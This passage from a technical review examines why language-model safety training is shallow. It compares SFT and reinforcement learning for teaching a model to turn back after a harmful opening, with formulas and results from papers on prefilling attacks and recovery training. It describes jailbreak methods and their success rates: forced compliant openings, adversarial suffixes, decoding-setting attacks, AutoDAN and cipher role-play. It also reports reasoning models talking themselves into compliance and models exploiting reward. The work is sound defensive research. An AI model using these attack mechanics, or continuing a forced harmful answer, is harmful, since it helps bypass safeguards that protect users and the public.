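$$P(\text{harmful}) = q\,(1-r)^m.$$

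An attacker who fixes the opening sets $q$ to 1. The table uses $m = 40$.

| Compliant openings | Chance of turning back per token | Harmful answers, model's own opening | Harmful answers, forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.26% | 13% |
| 0.02% | 0% | 0.02% | 100% |

With a 5% chance per token of turning back, a model recovers within 40 tokens in 87% of the answers that started badly. The model in the last row has the best safety score on plain requests, 99.98%, but has no protection when its opening is forced. A developer who tests only plain requests would choose it over the model that recovers. To reduce the harmful share under a forced opening to 1%, a model would need about an 11% chance per token of turning back.

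The constant chance is a simplification. It probably varies with what the model has just written, and it may fall as the harmful text gets longer.

In 1,000 rollouts from the model in the middle row, about 20 open compliantly. About 17 of these turn back and 3 end harmfully. If the RL reward depends only on whether the complete answer is safe, the 17 receive the same small positive advantage as any other refusal, and the 3 receive a large negative one. The update then makes the model more likely to turn back after a compliant opening and less likely to continue. SFT on written refusals has no loss term for these states.

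RL can strengthen existing recovery more easily than it can teach recovery to a model that never refuses after a compliant opening. All 20 of that model's compliant openings end harmfully, so the update lowers the probability of every token in those answers. This makes both the opening and the harmful continuation less likely, but no rollout contains a refusal after the opening for the update to reinforce. Kim and colleagues kept their initial SFT short, with a low learning rate, because they found that heavier training left the model too little variety to explore during RL.

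The scope of the reward also matters. Kim and colleagues compute the safety reward from the final answer alone, so a rollout that starts reasoning towards compliance but ends in a refusal receives the full safety reward. Jia and colleagues score the reasoning and the answer together, so the same rollout can lose reward for its bad start. Scoring both puts more pressure on the model to avoid harmful reasoning, while scoring only the answer more clearly rewards recovery from it.

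### Measurements on Llama-2 and Gemma

The premise that compliant prefixes return the model to its old behaviour is open to measurement, because developers of open models often release two versions. The base model has had only the first training on general text, and the chat model has also had instruction and safety training. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, define shallow alignment by comparing the two. Take the next-token distributions after the first $t$ tokens of an answer. Alignment is shallow if, for small $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, there are positions $t_1 \le t_2$ such that

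$$\mathrm{KL}\left[p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aligned}}\right] < \varepsilon_1 \;\text{ for } t < t_1, \qquad \left\|\pi_{\text{aligned}} - \pi_{\text{base}}\right\| < \varepsilon_2 \;\text{ for } t > t_2.$$

The aligned model matches its safety data early in the answer but is almost indistinguishable from the base model later on. So if an attacker supplies a harmful prefix longer than $t_2$, the model should continue it as the base model would.

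Qi and colleagues measured how much training had changed two older chat models, Llama-2-7B from 2023 and Gemma-7B from 2024, at each position in a harmful answer. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of their 330 harmful requests, then computed the KL divergence between the chat model's next-token distribution and the base model's at every position. For both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, so training had mostly changed the opening, at least on these harmful answers.

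Qi and colleagues also tested how fixing the opening words of an answer affects base models, which have had no safety training. With no fixed opening, the Llama-2 base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, and the Gemma base model 85.4%. Starting the answer with "I apologize" lowered both rates to about 14%. Starting it with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered them to 2.1% and 1.0%, close to the corresponding chat models' rates of 0% and 2.1%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could make them look safe by changing little more than the first few words, a possibility that Qi and colleagues call a shortcut.

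A harmful opening had the opposite effect on the Llama-2 chat model. The more of the harmful answer Qi and colleagues supplied, the more often it complied:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Most of the increase in harmful answers came from the first five forced tokens, and the rate had nearly levelled off by 20. With 40 tokens of a harmful answer in place, 57% of the chat model's answers were harmful, not far below the rate for its base model with no forced opening. By the earlier calculation, 57% corresponds to a chance of turning back of about 1.4% at each of 40 tokens. These chat models therefore had some ability to recover, though it was weak, and some of the answers that the judge passed may have been incoherent rather than refusals.

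The success rates are stronger evidence than the divergence curves. A modest KL divergence can hide a useful amount of recovery. Suppose that the base model gives a total probability of 0.1% to tokens that would begin a refusal, and the chat model gives them 5% and scales all other tokens down evenly. The divergence is

$$0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.001} + 0.95\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.999} \approx 0.15,$$

a small value, but a 5% chance per token is enough to turn back 87% of answers within 40 tokens. The divergence also registers every difference between a base model and a chat model, including style and formatting. A low value late in a harmful answer is consistent with poor recovery, and only the model's behaviour after a forced opening can confirm it.

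### Replications on newer models

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, repeated both measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. The divergence between the aligned and base versions fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on. Forcing only four tokens gave an attack success rate of 47.5%. The tokens that the base model still favoured more than the aligned one were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, not explicitly harmful terms, which is a further reason not to read the divergence as a direct measure of safety.

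Forcing a harmful opening on both a base model and its chat version tests the third premise more directly. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) makes this comparison for the Llama 3.1 8B pair, using a keyword count that covers outright refusals and cautionary language. The base model refused or added a caution 19% of the time and the chat model 35%. Training nearly doubled the rate, so "much as before" overstates the case, but about two thirds of the chat model's answers still contained neither a refusal nor a caution. The 19% supports the RL premise, because it suggests that the model sometimes recovers even without safety training, which gives RL something to reinforce.

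Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, extended the test to much longer openings and to models released in 2025. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, used the first part of each as the forced opening, and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 25 forced tokens cut refusal from about 100% to below 10%, both for older models and for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25% with 100 forced tokens. These figures somewhat understate recovery, because a model that began refusing after more than 50 tokens would count as a failure. They still show that the weakness persisted in models released in 2025.

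A result in the same paper fits the exposure-bias account well. Chat software puts a few special tokens before each answer to mark where the assistant's turn begins. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, the models often refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. The request and the harmful text were still in the context, so the model could evidently recognise what was wrong with them. The marker made the context resemble the start of an answer, where refusal training takes place. The result is not conclusive, because the marker could also work by interrupting a general tendency to continue whatever text is under way.

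### Predictions

If exposure bias explains weak refusal, **RL should beat SFT by the widest margin when something disrupts the opening of the model's output.** In the worked example, the models with and without recovery differ by less than 2 percentage points on plain requests and by 87 points under a forced opening. Kim and colleagues' comparison can test this prediction. From the same starting model and prompts, they trained one version by SFT on eight pieces of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning per prompt and another by RL on eight of its own rollouts. They then attacked both versions, first with a search for text that disrupts the beginning of the reasoning and then with reworded requests. Exposure bias predicts a larger advantage for RL under the first attack. Even a clear win for RL would leave the cause uncertain, because the two versions differ in their feedback as well as in the source of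 their training answers.

Because of that ambiguity, it is more informative to test another prediction, that on-policy data should help even when the teacher stays the same. Fu and colleagues tested this with on-policy distillation, where the teacher was a frozen copy of the model instructed to respond safely. Before training, they compared this teacher with the unprompted model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 500 harmful answers that the unprompted model had written. The divergence between the two peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after position 30. Words like "Sure" and "Certainly" accounted for much of it.

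This pattern limits what on-policy distillation can teach. Far into a harmful answer, a model instructed to be safe makes mostly the same predictions as one without those instructions, so distilling from it does little to correct the student. DAgger has the same limit in states from which its expert could not recover. If the exposure bias account is right, on-policy data should help most early in the answer and much less after a long harmful prefix.

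Finally, **models trained with RL should recover from forced openings.** Their divergence from the base model should also remain high beyond the first few tokens of a harmful answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that, for a model trained to reason about safety with automatically checkable rewards, divergence was high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general prompts. This agrees with the prediction, but a change in how the model phrases its reasoning could also produce high divergence, so this result is not yet evidence of recovery.

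Production models usually go through both SFT and RL, yet gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly failed to switch to refusing after a long enough harmful opening. Either RL does not teach recovery in the way described in the fourth premise, or these models sampled too few compliant openings during training for RL to teach it.

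## The case that reinforcement learning misses the same states

RL can reinforce recovery only in rollouts that start by complying with a harmful request, and Qi and colleagues objected that a model that refuses well produces very few of these. RL would then miss the same compliant openings as SFT, which leaves them out because nobody writes them into the data.

### Compliant openings in a training run

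Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 harmful prompts, samples 8 rollouts per prompt and goes through the set 3 times, for a total of 24,000 answers. If the model opens compliantly once in 10,000 answers, it will write 2.4 compliant openings per run on average, and there is a 9% chance that it writes none. If it goes on to refuse after one in five of those openings, the run will contain about half an example of recovery on average.

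Is one in 10,000 realistic? Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests, with no attack, to five open models. They first took one answer per request, with the model always picking its most probable token, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request. Four of the models gave these results:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
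|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On 82% of the requests, Olmo-3-7B wrote no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so its failure rate on each of those is probably below 3 in 10,000. One in 10,000 is a fair guess for the safest of these models but too low for Llama-3.1-8B. The counts include only answers that ended harmfully, so any that began to comply and then turned back would add to them. On the other hand, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would report at least one "harmful" answer on 63% of requests even if every answer were safe, so the higher figures may partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

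Safety training can also keep RL from reinforcing bad behaviour, for the same reason. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes RL in an environment where harmful behaviour could earn reward. Two 7-billion-parameter base models learned to exploit it, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. The paper attributes this to on-policy training reinforcing only what the model already generates, since safety training had made harmful behaviour unlikely. If that is right, such a model also has little chance to practise recovering from harmful behaviour, because it rarely produces any during RL.

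### Groups whose rewards are all equal

Group-relative methods such as GRPO lose even some of the rare examples, because a group whose rewards are all equal has zero advantages and contributes nothing to the update. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that loss curves and accuracy look stable while this happens. With yes-or-no rewards and a failure probability of $p$ per rollout, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts carries no signal is

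$$(1-p)^G + p^G,$$

a quantity that *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses to explain stalled training on hard problems. For $p = 1/10{,}000$ and $G = 8$ it is 99.92%. Of the 3,000 groups in the run above, two or three would carry any signal.

Successful recoveries influence training less often than failures do. A rollout that opens compliantly and then refuses earns the same reward as an ordinary refusal, so it receives a positive advantage only if another rollout in its group ends harmfully. In the earlier example, the model opens compliantly in 2% of answers and ends harmfully in 0.26%. With groups of eight, only about 1.8% of its recoveries share a group with a failure, and the rest have no effect on the update. Training still lowers the probability of the harmful answers it samples, which leaves more probability for the alternatives at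 each step, including refusals.

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) offers a partial answer. As a model improves, its few remaining failures get increasingly negative advantages because GRPO divides by a shrinking standard deviation. But a lone failure in a group of $G$ gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which for a group of eight is about −2.6, compared with about −1 without the division. That increase does little to offset the rarity of a failure that occurs one time in 10,000.

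Other RL algorithms have a related problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times $\sigma^{2/3}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. The constant depends on the answer length and the network. The result extends to PPO, an older algorithm that does not need groups. They were mainly concerned with prompts on which a model reliably does badly, and found that a short round of SFT helped by making the rewards more varied. With refusal the opposite happens, since SFT on written refusals makes the rewards more alike. Kim and colleagues saw something similar in early RL runs on harmful prompts alone, where the reward quickly levelled off near its maximum and the answers became much shorter. This is harmless for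 ordinary use, because the model already earns nearly all the available reward.

### Expected harm and the harm horizon

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, goes further and argues that standard RL would stay shallow however well it was optimised. (RLHF is RL with a reward learned from human ratings.) The paper is purely theoretical. For a fixed prompt, let $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for the complete answer. Training minimises

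$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm counts against staying close to the base model.

Partway through an answer, the expected harm is the average harm over all the ways the model might finish:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y) \mid y_1,\dots,y_t].$$

The model in the earlier example opens compliantly 2% of the time and then has a 5% chance of turning back at each of the next 40 tokens. Before the first token, its expected harm is 0.26%. A refusing opening lowers this to 0, and a compliant one raises it to 13%. If the model still hasn't turned back after 20 more tokens, the expected harm is 36%, and if it hasn't after all 40, it is 100%.

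The sequence $h_0, h_1, \dots$ is a martingale, meaning the average of the next value always equals the current one. Here, 2% of 13% plus 98% of 0 gives the original 0.26%. The steps $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ therefore average zero, and steps at different positions are uncorrelated. Young calls $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$ the harm information at position $t$. These values sum to the total variance of the harm score, so each one measures how much of the outcome is decided at that position.

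The same decomposition gives the gradient. The policy gradient multiplies the harm of the whole answer by the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ over all positions. Replace the harm by its average plus the steps $\Delta_s$, and most of the products vanish. A step before position $t$ is already settled when the model chooses $y_t$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages zero. A step after position $t$ averages zero whatever token the model has chosen. Only the products with $s = t$ remain:

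$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The training signal at a position thus depends on how much the choice of token there changes the expected harm.

Suppose the first $k$ tokens fully determine how harmful the answer is. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. Beyond it, $h_t$ is the same whichever token comes next, so the covariance is zero and those positions contribute nothing to the gradient. This is the zero-gradient theorem. In a softer version, where later tokens matter a little, the squared size of the gradient at position $t$ is at most a constant times $I_t$. If each position had its own parameters, the KL divergence from the base model at the optimum would also be of order $\lambda^2 I_t$ for small $\lambda$. That would reproduce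 the early peak that Qi and colleagues measured. Lyu and colleagues derive a similar early concentration for SFT from a different cause.

Young's remedy adds a penalty for failing to recover on prefixes that come from outside the model:

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_t\in\mathcal{R}\mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

$Q$ is a distribution over harmful prefixes, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma \le 1$ controls how quickly it fades with depth. Beyond the horizon, the best response to this penalty raises the log-odds of a recovery token by $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$. If the base model recovers with a probability of 1% at some position, a shift of 5 raises this to 60%. If the base probability is one in a million, reaching 50% requires a shift of 13.8.

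Fading lets a long enough harmful prefix succeed. With $\mu = 14$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a base probability of 1%, the probability of recovery stays above 50% for about 110 tokens. With $\gamma = 1$, no prefix is long enough, but the model has to move away from the base model at every position. The token set is also a crude proxy for refusal, since "I", one of Young's examples, can also begin the next sentence of a burglary guide.

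### Late refusals and the horizon

The zero-gradient theorem is correct, but it assumes that an answer's early tokens determine how harmful it is, which is rarely exactly true. The assumption fails if a late refusal can make the answer safe. Young's own robustness result assumes that the base model gives recovery tokens some probability at every position, as any language model of this type does. Where such a token leads to a safe answer, the expected harm still depends on whether the model samples it.

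How much remains undecided after the opening is easy to work out in the simple model. Let $q$ be the chance of a compliant opening and $s$ the chance that such an answer ends harmfully. The opening then accounts for a share

$$\frac{s(1-q)}{1-qs}$$

of the total harm information, which is close to $s$ when $q$ is small. For a model that never turns back, $s = 1$ and the opening settles everything, as Young assumes. For the model with a 5% chance per token of turning back, the share is 13%, and the other 87% of the harm information lies in the next 40 tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 57% of requests after 40 forced tokens. If it did about as badly after its own compliant openings, more than 40% of the harm information would come later.

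Training can reduce the probability of a harmful response, $P(\text{harmful}) = q(1-r)^m$, by lowering $q$, the chance of a compliant opening, or by raising $r$, the chance of turning back at each of $m$ later tokens. A small change in the log-odds of $r$ affects this probability $mr/(1-q)$ times as much as an equal change in the log-odds of $q$. For $m = 40$, $r = 5\%$ and $q = 2\%$, the gradient for turning back is about twice as large as the gradient for the opening. For $r = 0.1\%$, it is only 4% as large. Both gradients are proportional to $q$, so both shrink as compliant openings become rarer.

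Whether Young's horizon applies depends on what counts as harm. It does apply once an answer contains working instructions, because a later apology does not undo them. An answer that has only reached "Sure, here's a detailed guide" has not yet disclosed anything. The horizon therefore fits long harmful prefixes better than the short compliant openings that attackers often use.

In an appendix, Young considers models whose positions all share the same parameters, as they do in real models. Training on early tokens then also changes the model's behavior at later positions, but Young predicts that this will not increase recovery. The proof shows only that these later changes are uncorrelated with harm, which is automatically true once harm no longer varies. The changes could still make refusals more likely. After forced harmful openings, the Llama 3.1 8B chat model refused or added a caution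 nearly twice as often as its base model, so its training, whatever the mix of SFT and RL, affected its behavior in those states to some extent.

### The exact optimum

Young's objective has a known exact solution, and it does not leave late positions unchanged. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the general form, the base distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward. With harm as a negative reward, this becomes

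$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}(y)}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}(y)}.$$

To check it, write out the divergence of any policy $\pi$ from $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + \log Z.$$

The first two terms on the right are the training objective. Since $\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the objective is smallest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at $\pi = \pi^*$.

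For behaviour after a harmful prefix, divide by the probability of that prefix:

$$\pi^*(y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t})\,e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}(y)}\mid y_{\le t}\big]}.$$

If all continuations are equally harmful, the exponentials cancel and the base model's behaviour remains, which is Young's result. If some continuations are safer than others, the optimum favours the safer ones, however unlikely the prefix is. Young's appendix has a token-by-token formula of this kind for positions within the horizon, but it is only approximate because it leaves out the KL penalty on later tokens.

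If harm is either 0 or 1, the optimal policy for this objective has $e^\lambda$ times the base model's odds of a safe ending after any prefix. The Llama-2 base model answered 68.6% of harmful requests harmfully. Cutting that to 0.1% takes $\lambda \approx 7.7$, which multiplies the odds by about 2,200. If the base model ended safely only 1% of the time after some harmful prefix, the optimal policy would do so 96% of the time. The released chat model answered at most 0.1% of plain harmful requests harmfully, yet it often failed after a forced opening. Its training differed in detail from this objective, but a policy near the optimum should have recovered far more often.

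The optimum still says little about what a finite training run will reach, because the cost of a mistake depends on how often the policy makes it. The divergence from the optimum is a sum over positions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

and each prefix counts in proportion to its probability under the current policy. A policy that turns back 1% of the time where the optimum turns back 96% of the time has a divergence of about 3.05 after that prefix. If it writes the prefix once in 10,000 answers, the mistake adds 0.0003 to a loss whose minimum is about 1.16. In a run of 24,000 answers, sampling noise would swamp a difference that small. When the harm of the answer is still open, the shallowness comes from rare visits, and the objective itself favours recovery.

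This conclusion depends on the KL penalty, which many recent training runs omit. Without it, a policy that always refused from the first word would receive the full reward whatever it did after a forced opening, so the objective would not favour recovering from one.

The derivation also explains why Young's recovery penalty should work in principle. The penalty uses prefixes drawn from $Q$, and Young notes that its effective strength after a prefix grows with the ratio of that prefix's probability under $Q$ to its probability under the model. If a prefix appears in one out of ten examples from $Q$ but the model would write it only once in 10,000, the penalty is 1,000 times as strong as it would be if prefixes were sampled from the model. Some researchers have since tried a practical version, starting RL from harmful reasoning that they insert.

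### Ways to meet more compliant openings

The rate of one in 10,000 applies to a model that already refuses reliably, but RL may start much earlier. If a model begins with compliant openings in 10% of its answers and the rate halves every 1,000 rollouts, it will write about 144 of them before they disappear, 60 times as many as in the first calculation. Light SFT before RL, which Kim and colleagues recommend for the sake of variety, should make this period longer. Later training might still weaken the model's ability to recover from such openings, since it would no longer practice doing so.

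Harder prompts also extend the period in which rollouts include harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword harmful requests 25 ways without trying to attack the model. For Phi-4, the worst rewording of one request about spreading xenophobia raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A group of eight rollouts would almost never include a harmful answer to the original request, but would include at least one to the reworded version more than 80% of the time.

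The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows this in a real training run. The Qwen team sampled eight answers from Qwen3-4B to each harmful prompt in WildJailbreak, a public collection in which many prompts disguise their purpose. They discarded every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 6,700 prompts when the model answered directly and 13,700 when it reasoned first. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), the disguised harmful prompts alone number 82,728, so if the team used the full collection, it kept at most about 8% of the harmful prompts in the first case and 17% in the second.

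When it answered directly before training, the model gave safe answers to 47.5% of a test set made up mostly of disguised harmful prompts. If every prompt had that chance of a safe answer, fewer than 1% of groups would have been uniform. The filter removed a much larger share, which suggests that the model was consistently safe on some prompts and consistently unsafe on others. The objection about equal rewards therefore holds for most prompts, but thousands of useful ones remained.

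With a reward for safety alone, the share of safe answers rose to 99.7%, and the model refused 96.6% of the time. At that level, about 98% of groups of eight would be entirely safe, so the model would have little left to learn even from these disguised prompts. A second reward, which also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, produced 86.5% safe answers with only 5.3% refusals. Graded scores like these keep the rewards in a group from being equal, but the differences may reflect helpfulness more than recovery.

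A fixed set of prompts becomes less useful in this way, so *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompts along with the model. The same model rewrites harmful and harmless requests as the attacker and answers them as the defender. The attacker earns reward when the defender fails, which trains it to keep finding prompts that work. Compared with training on a fixed set of attacks, this made models substantially more robust across 14 benchmarks, and it cut attack success by up to 95% on models that already had safety training.

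Liu and colleagues also prove that at equilibrium, where neither role can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof assumes that a flat refusal earns a reward of zero, and they acknowledge that real training may not reach an exact equilibrium. More importantly for recovery, the guarantee does not cover an answer whose opening someone else supplies, because the attacker chooses only the prompt and the defender writes every token of its answer.

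Long reasoning is another source of compliant states. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of drifting towards compliance, a ten-token opening would go wrong 0.1% of the time, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning would go wrong 9.5% of the time. The number of usable prompts doubled in the Qwen experiment, which fits this, although the safety reward there also covered the reasoning and so gave each rollout a second place to fail.

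Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found much more drift in models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. Without any attack, the original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, the reasoning included a step that justified complying, such as a guess that the user was a security professional. In more than 85% of the reasoning with such a step, the model had also correctly identified the request as harmful. RL on these models would constantly sample compliant reasoning. Such samples may become rare, however, since training on as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning raised one model's refusal rate above 95%.

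A model may also fail to learn from a state that it meets only sometimes. *TAP* (2026) studies agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, in settings where acting without checking is usually harmless but causes damage in about 10% of episodes. The harmful episodes carried only 2% to 10% of the weight in the training objective. Before training, the agents sometimes checked first, but GRPO made this rarer because acting directly earned more reward on average. Something similar could happen to refusal if a model trains on many harmless requests, where it is rewarded for continuing after "Sure", and on very few harmful requests where its response also begins with "Sure".

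### Whether RL only reweights existing behaviour

A more general objection is that RL cannot create recovery at all. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, argue that RL only redistributes probability among things a model can already do. They take this idea from studies of RL for reasoning and infer that safety training will fail on attacks unlike those it has covered. To test this, they attacked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm, and disguised the requests with up to three techniques at once. One technique alone had a success rate of 14.3%. The rate was 71.4% for all three together and for one of the pairs.

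These percentages correspond to one and five of the seven categories, so they give little idea of how many of the 70 prompts succeeded. Shida and colleagues tested one model and did not compare it with an SFT-only version or a version from before RL. The experiment shows that defences against single techniques can fail against combinations, but not that RL caused the weakness or that it only redistributes probability.

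Evidence from reasoning tasks is mixed. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), RL enabled a model to reliably solve, within 16 attempts, a set of hard problems that it had almost never solved in 1,024 attempts before RL. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that such gains depend on the starting model. In its experiments, RL improved only models that already reached some complete solutions, and mastering the separate steps was not enough.

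Recovery probably meets that condition for many prompts, since even the Llama 3.1 8B base model sometimes recovered. If so, the claim about redistribution barely weakens the case for RL. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ only reweights the base model's answers, yet it raises the chance of recovery from 1% to 96%.

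## The case that supervised recovery examples are enough

SFT on written refusals and RL may both miss the states that follow a compliant opening, but a developer can write those states into the training data. On this view, the states the data covers matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. The RL run in the earlier calculation produced 24,000 answers, including about 2.4 compliant openings and 0.5 recoveries. Qi and colleagues used supervised training with only 256 harmful prompts, and each pass through them included about 128 recoveries.

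### How to build a recovery example

A recovery example starts from a harmful prompt $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The developer keeps the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and puts the refusal directly after them. For the burglary request, the result might read "Sure, here's a detailed guide I cannot fulfill your request." The loss covers only the refusal:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, h_{\le k}, r_{<t})$$

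The harmful tokens are context, like the prompt, so training does not reward the model for writing them. The example is an ordinary refusal example when $k = 0$, and when $k > 0$ it supplies the terms that ordinary refusal data lacks.

Like DAgger, the method adds off-course states to the training data and labels them with the right action. These labels are easier to get than the next-word labels that Ranzato and colleagues lacked, because the same refusal is acceptable after almost any prefix of a harmful answer. But the prefix usually comes from another model's answer, so DAgger's guarantee, which covers only states the learner itself reaches, does not apply.

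A weaker guarantee does hold. Let $f(p)$ be the probability that the model fails to turn back after prefix $p$. Let $Q$ be the distribution of prefixes in training and $D$ the distribution of prefixes in use, whether they come from the model's mistakes or from an attacker. If no prefix is more than $C$ times as likely under $D$ as under $Q$, then

$$\sum_p D(p)\,f(p) \;\le\; C\sum_p Q(p)\,f(p).$$

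If $C = 5$, a model that fails after 1% of training prefixes therefore fails at most 5% of the time in use. If $D$ contains prefixes that $Q$ never produces, no finite $C$ exists and the bound does not limit the failure rate. This is usually the case when prefixes are compared token by token, because two writers seldom produce the same twenty tokens. The method depends on the model responding to new harmful prefixes as it does to the ones it trained on, and only experiments can show to what extent it does.

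### Results on Llama-2

Meta had not published its training pipeline for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so Qi and colleagues further trained the finished 2023 model. They set $k = 0$ half of the time and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, they added harmless instructions paired with the original model's answers. The recovery examples had a weight of 0.2 in the loss and the harmless ones 0.8.

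| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

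All four prefilling tests used prefix lengths covered in training. The other two attacks, a suffix attack and a decoding attack, were new to the model. The decoding attack varies settings such as temperature and samples until a harmful answer turns up. In both, the model writes its own opening, so the improvement extended to some states beyond the inserted prefixes. But the improvement was uneven. On HEx-PHI, the same 330 requests used in the earlier experiments, the suffix attack still succeeded about half as often as before.

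The repair made the model only slightly less useful. Its win rate on ordinary instructions against answers from an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Performance on ordinary instructions is weak evidence about over-refusal, however. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety, although in several cases the attack succeeded less often than it did on the original model.

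### A refusal target at every position

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, counted where refusals occur when a model is under attack. Across 800 attacked requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, refused 480 times, and 478 of those refusals began within the first five tokens. Their method, DeRTa (Decoupled Refusal Training), has two parts, which appear as the two terms of its loss:

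$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The term on the left is a recovery example whose harmful answer is cut off at a random point. The sum on the right makes "sorry" the target for the next token at every position of that answer. A 200-token harmful answer therefore gives 200 labelled states, whereas a recovery example gives one switch to refusal. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues generated the harmful answers with a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned to comply.

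They trained base models on 60,000 helpful examples and 3,000 harmful instructions, with each part of the method on its own and then with both. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-70B:

| Attack | Plain refusals | Recovery prefixes | "Sorry" targets | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request recast as text to continue | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Automated prompt search (AutoDAN) | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
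| Cipher role-play | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
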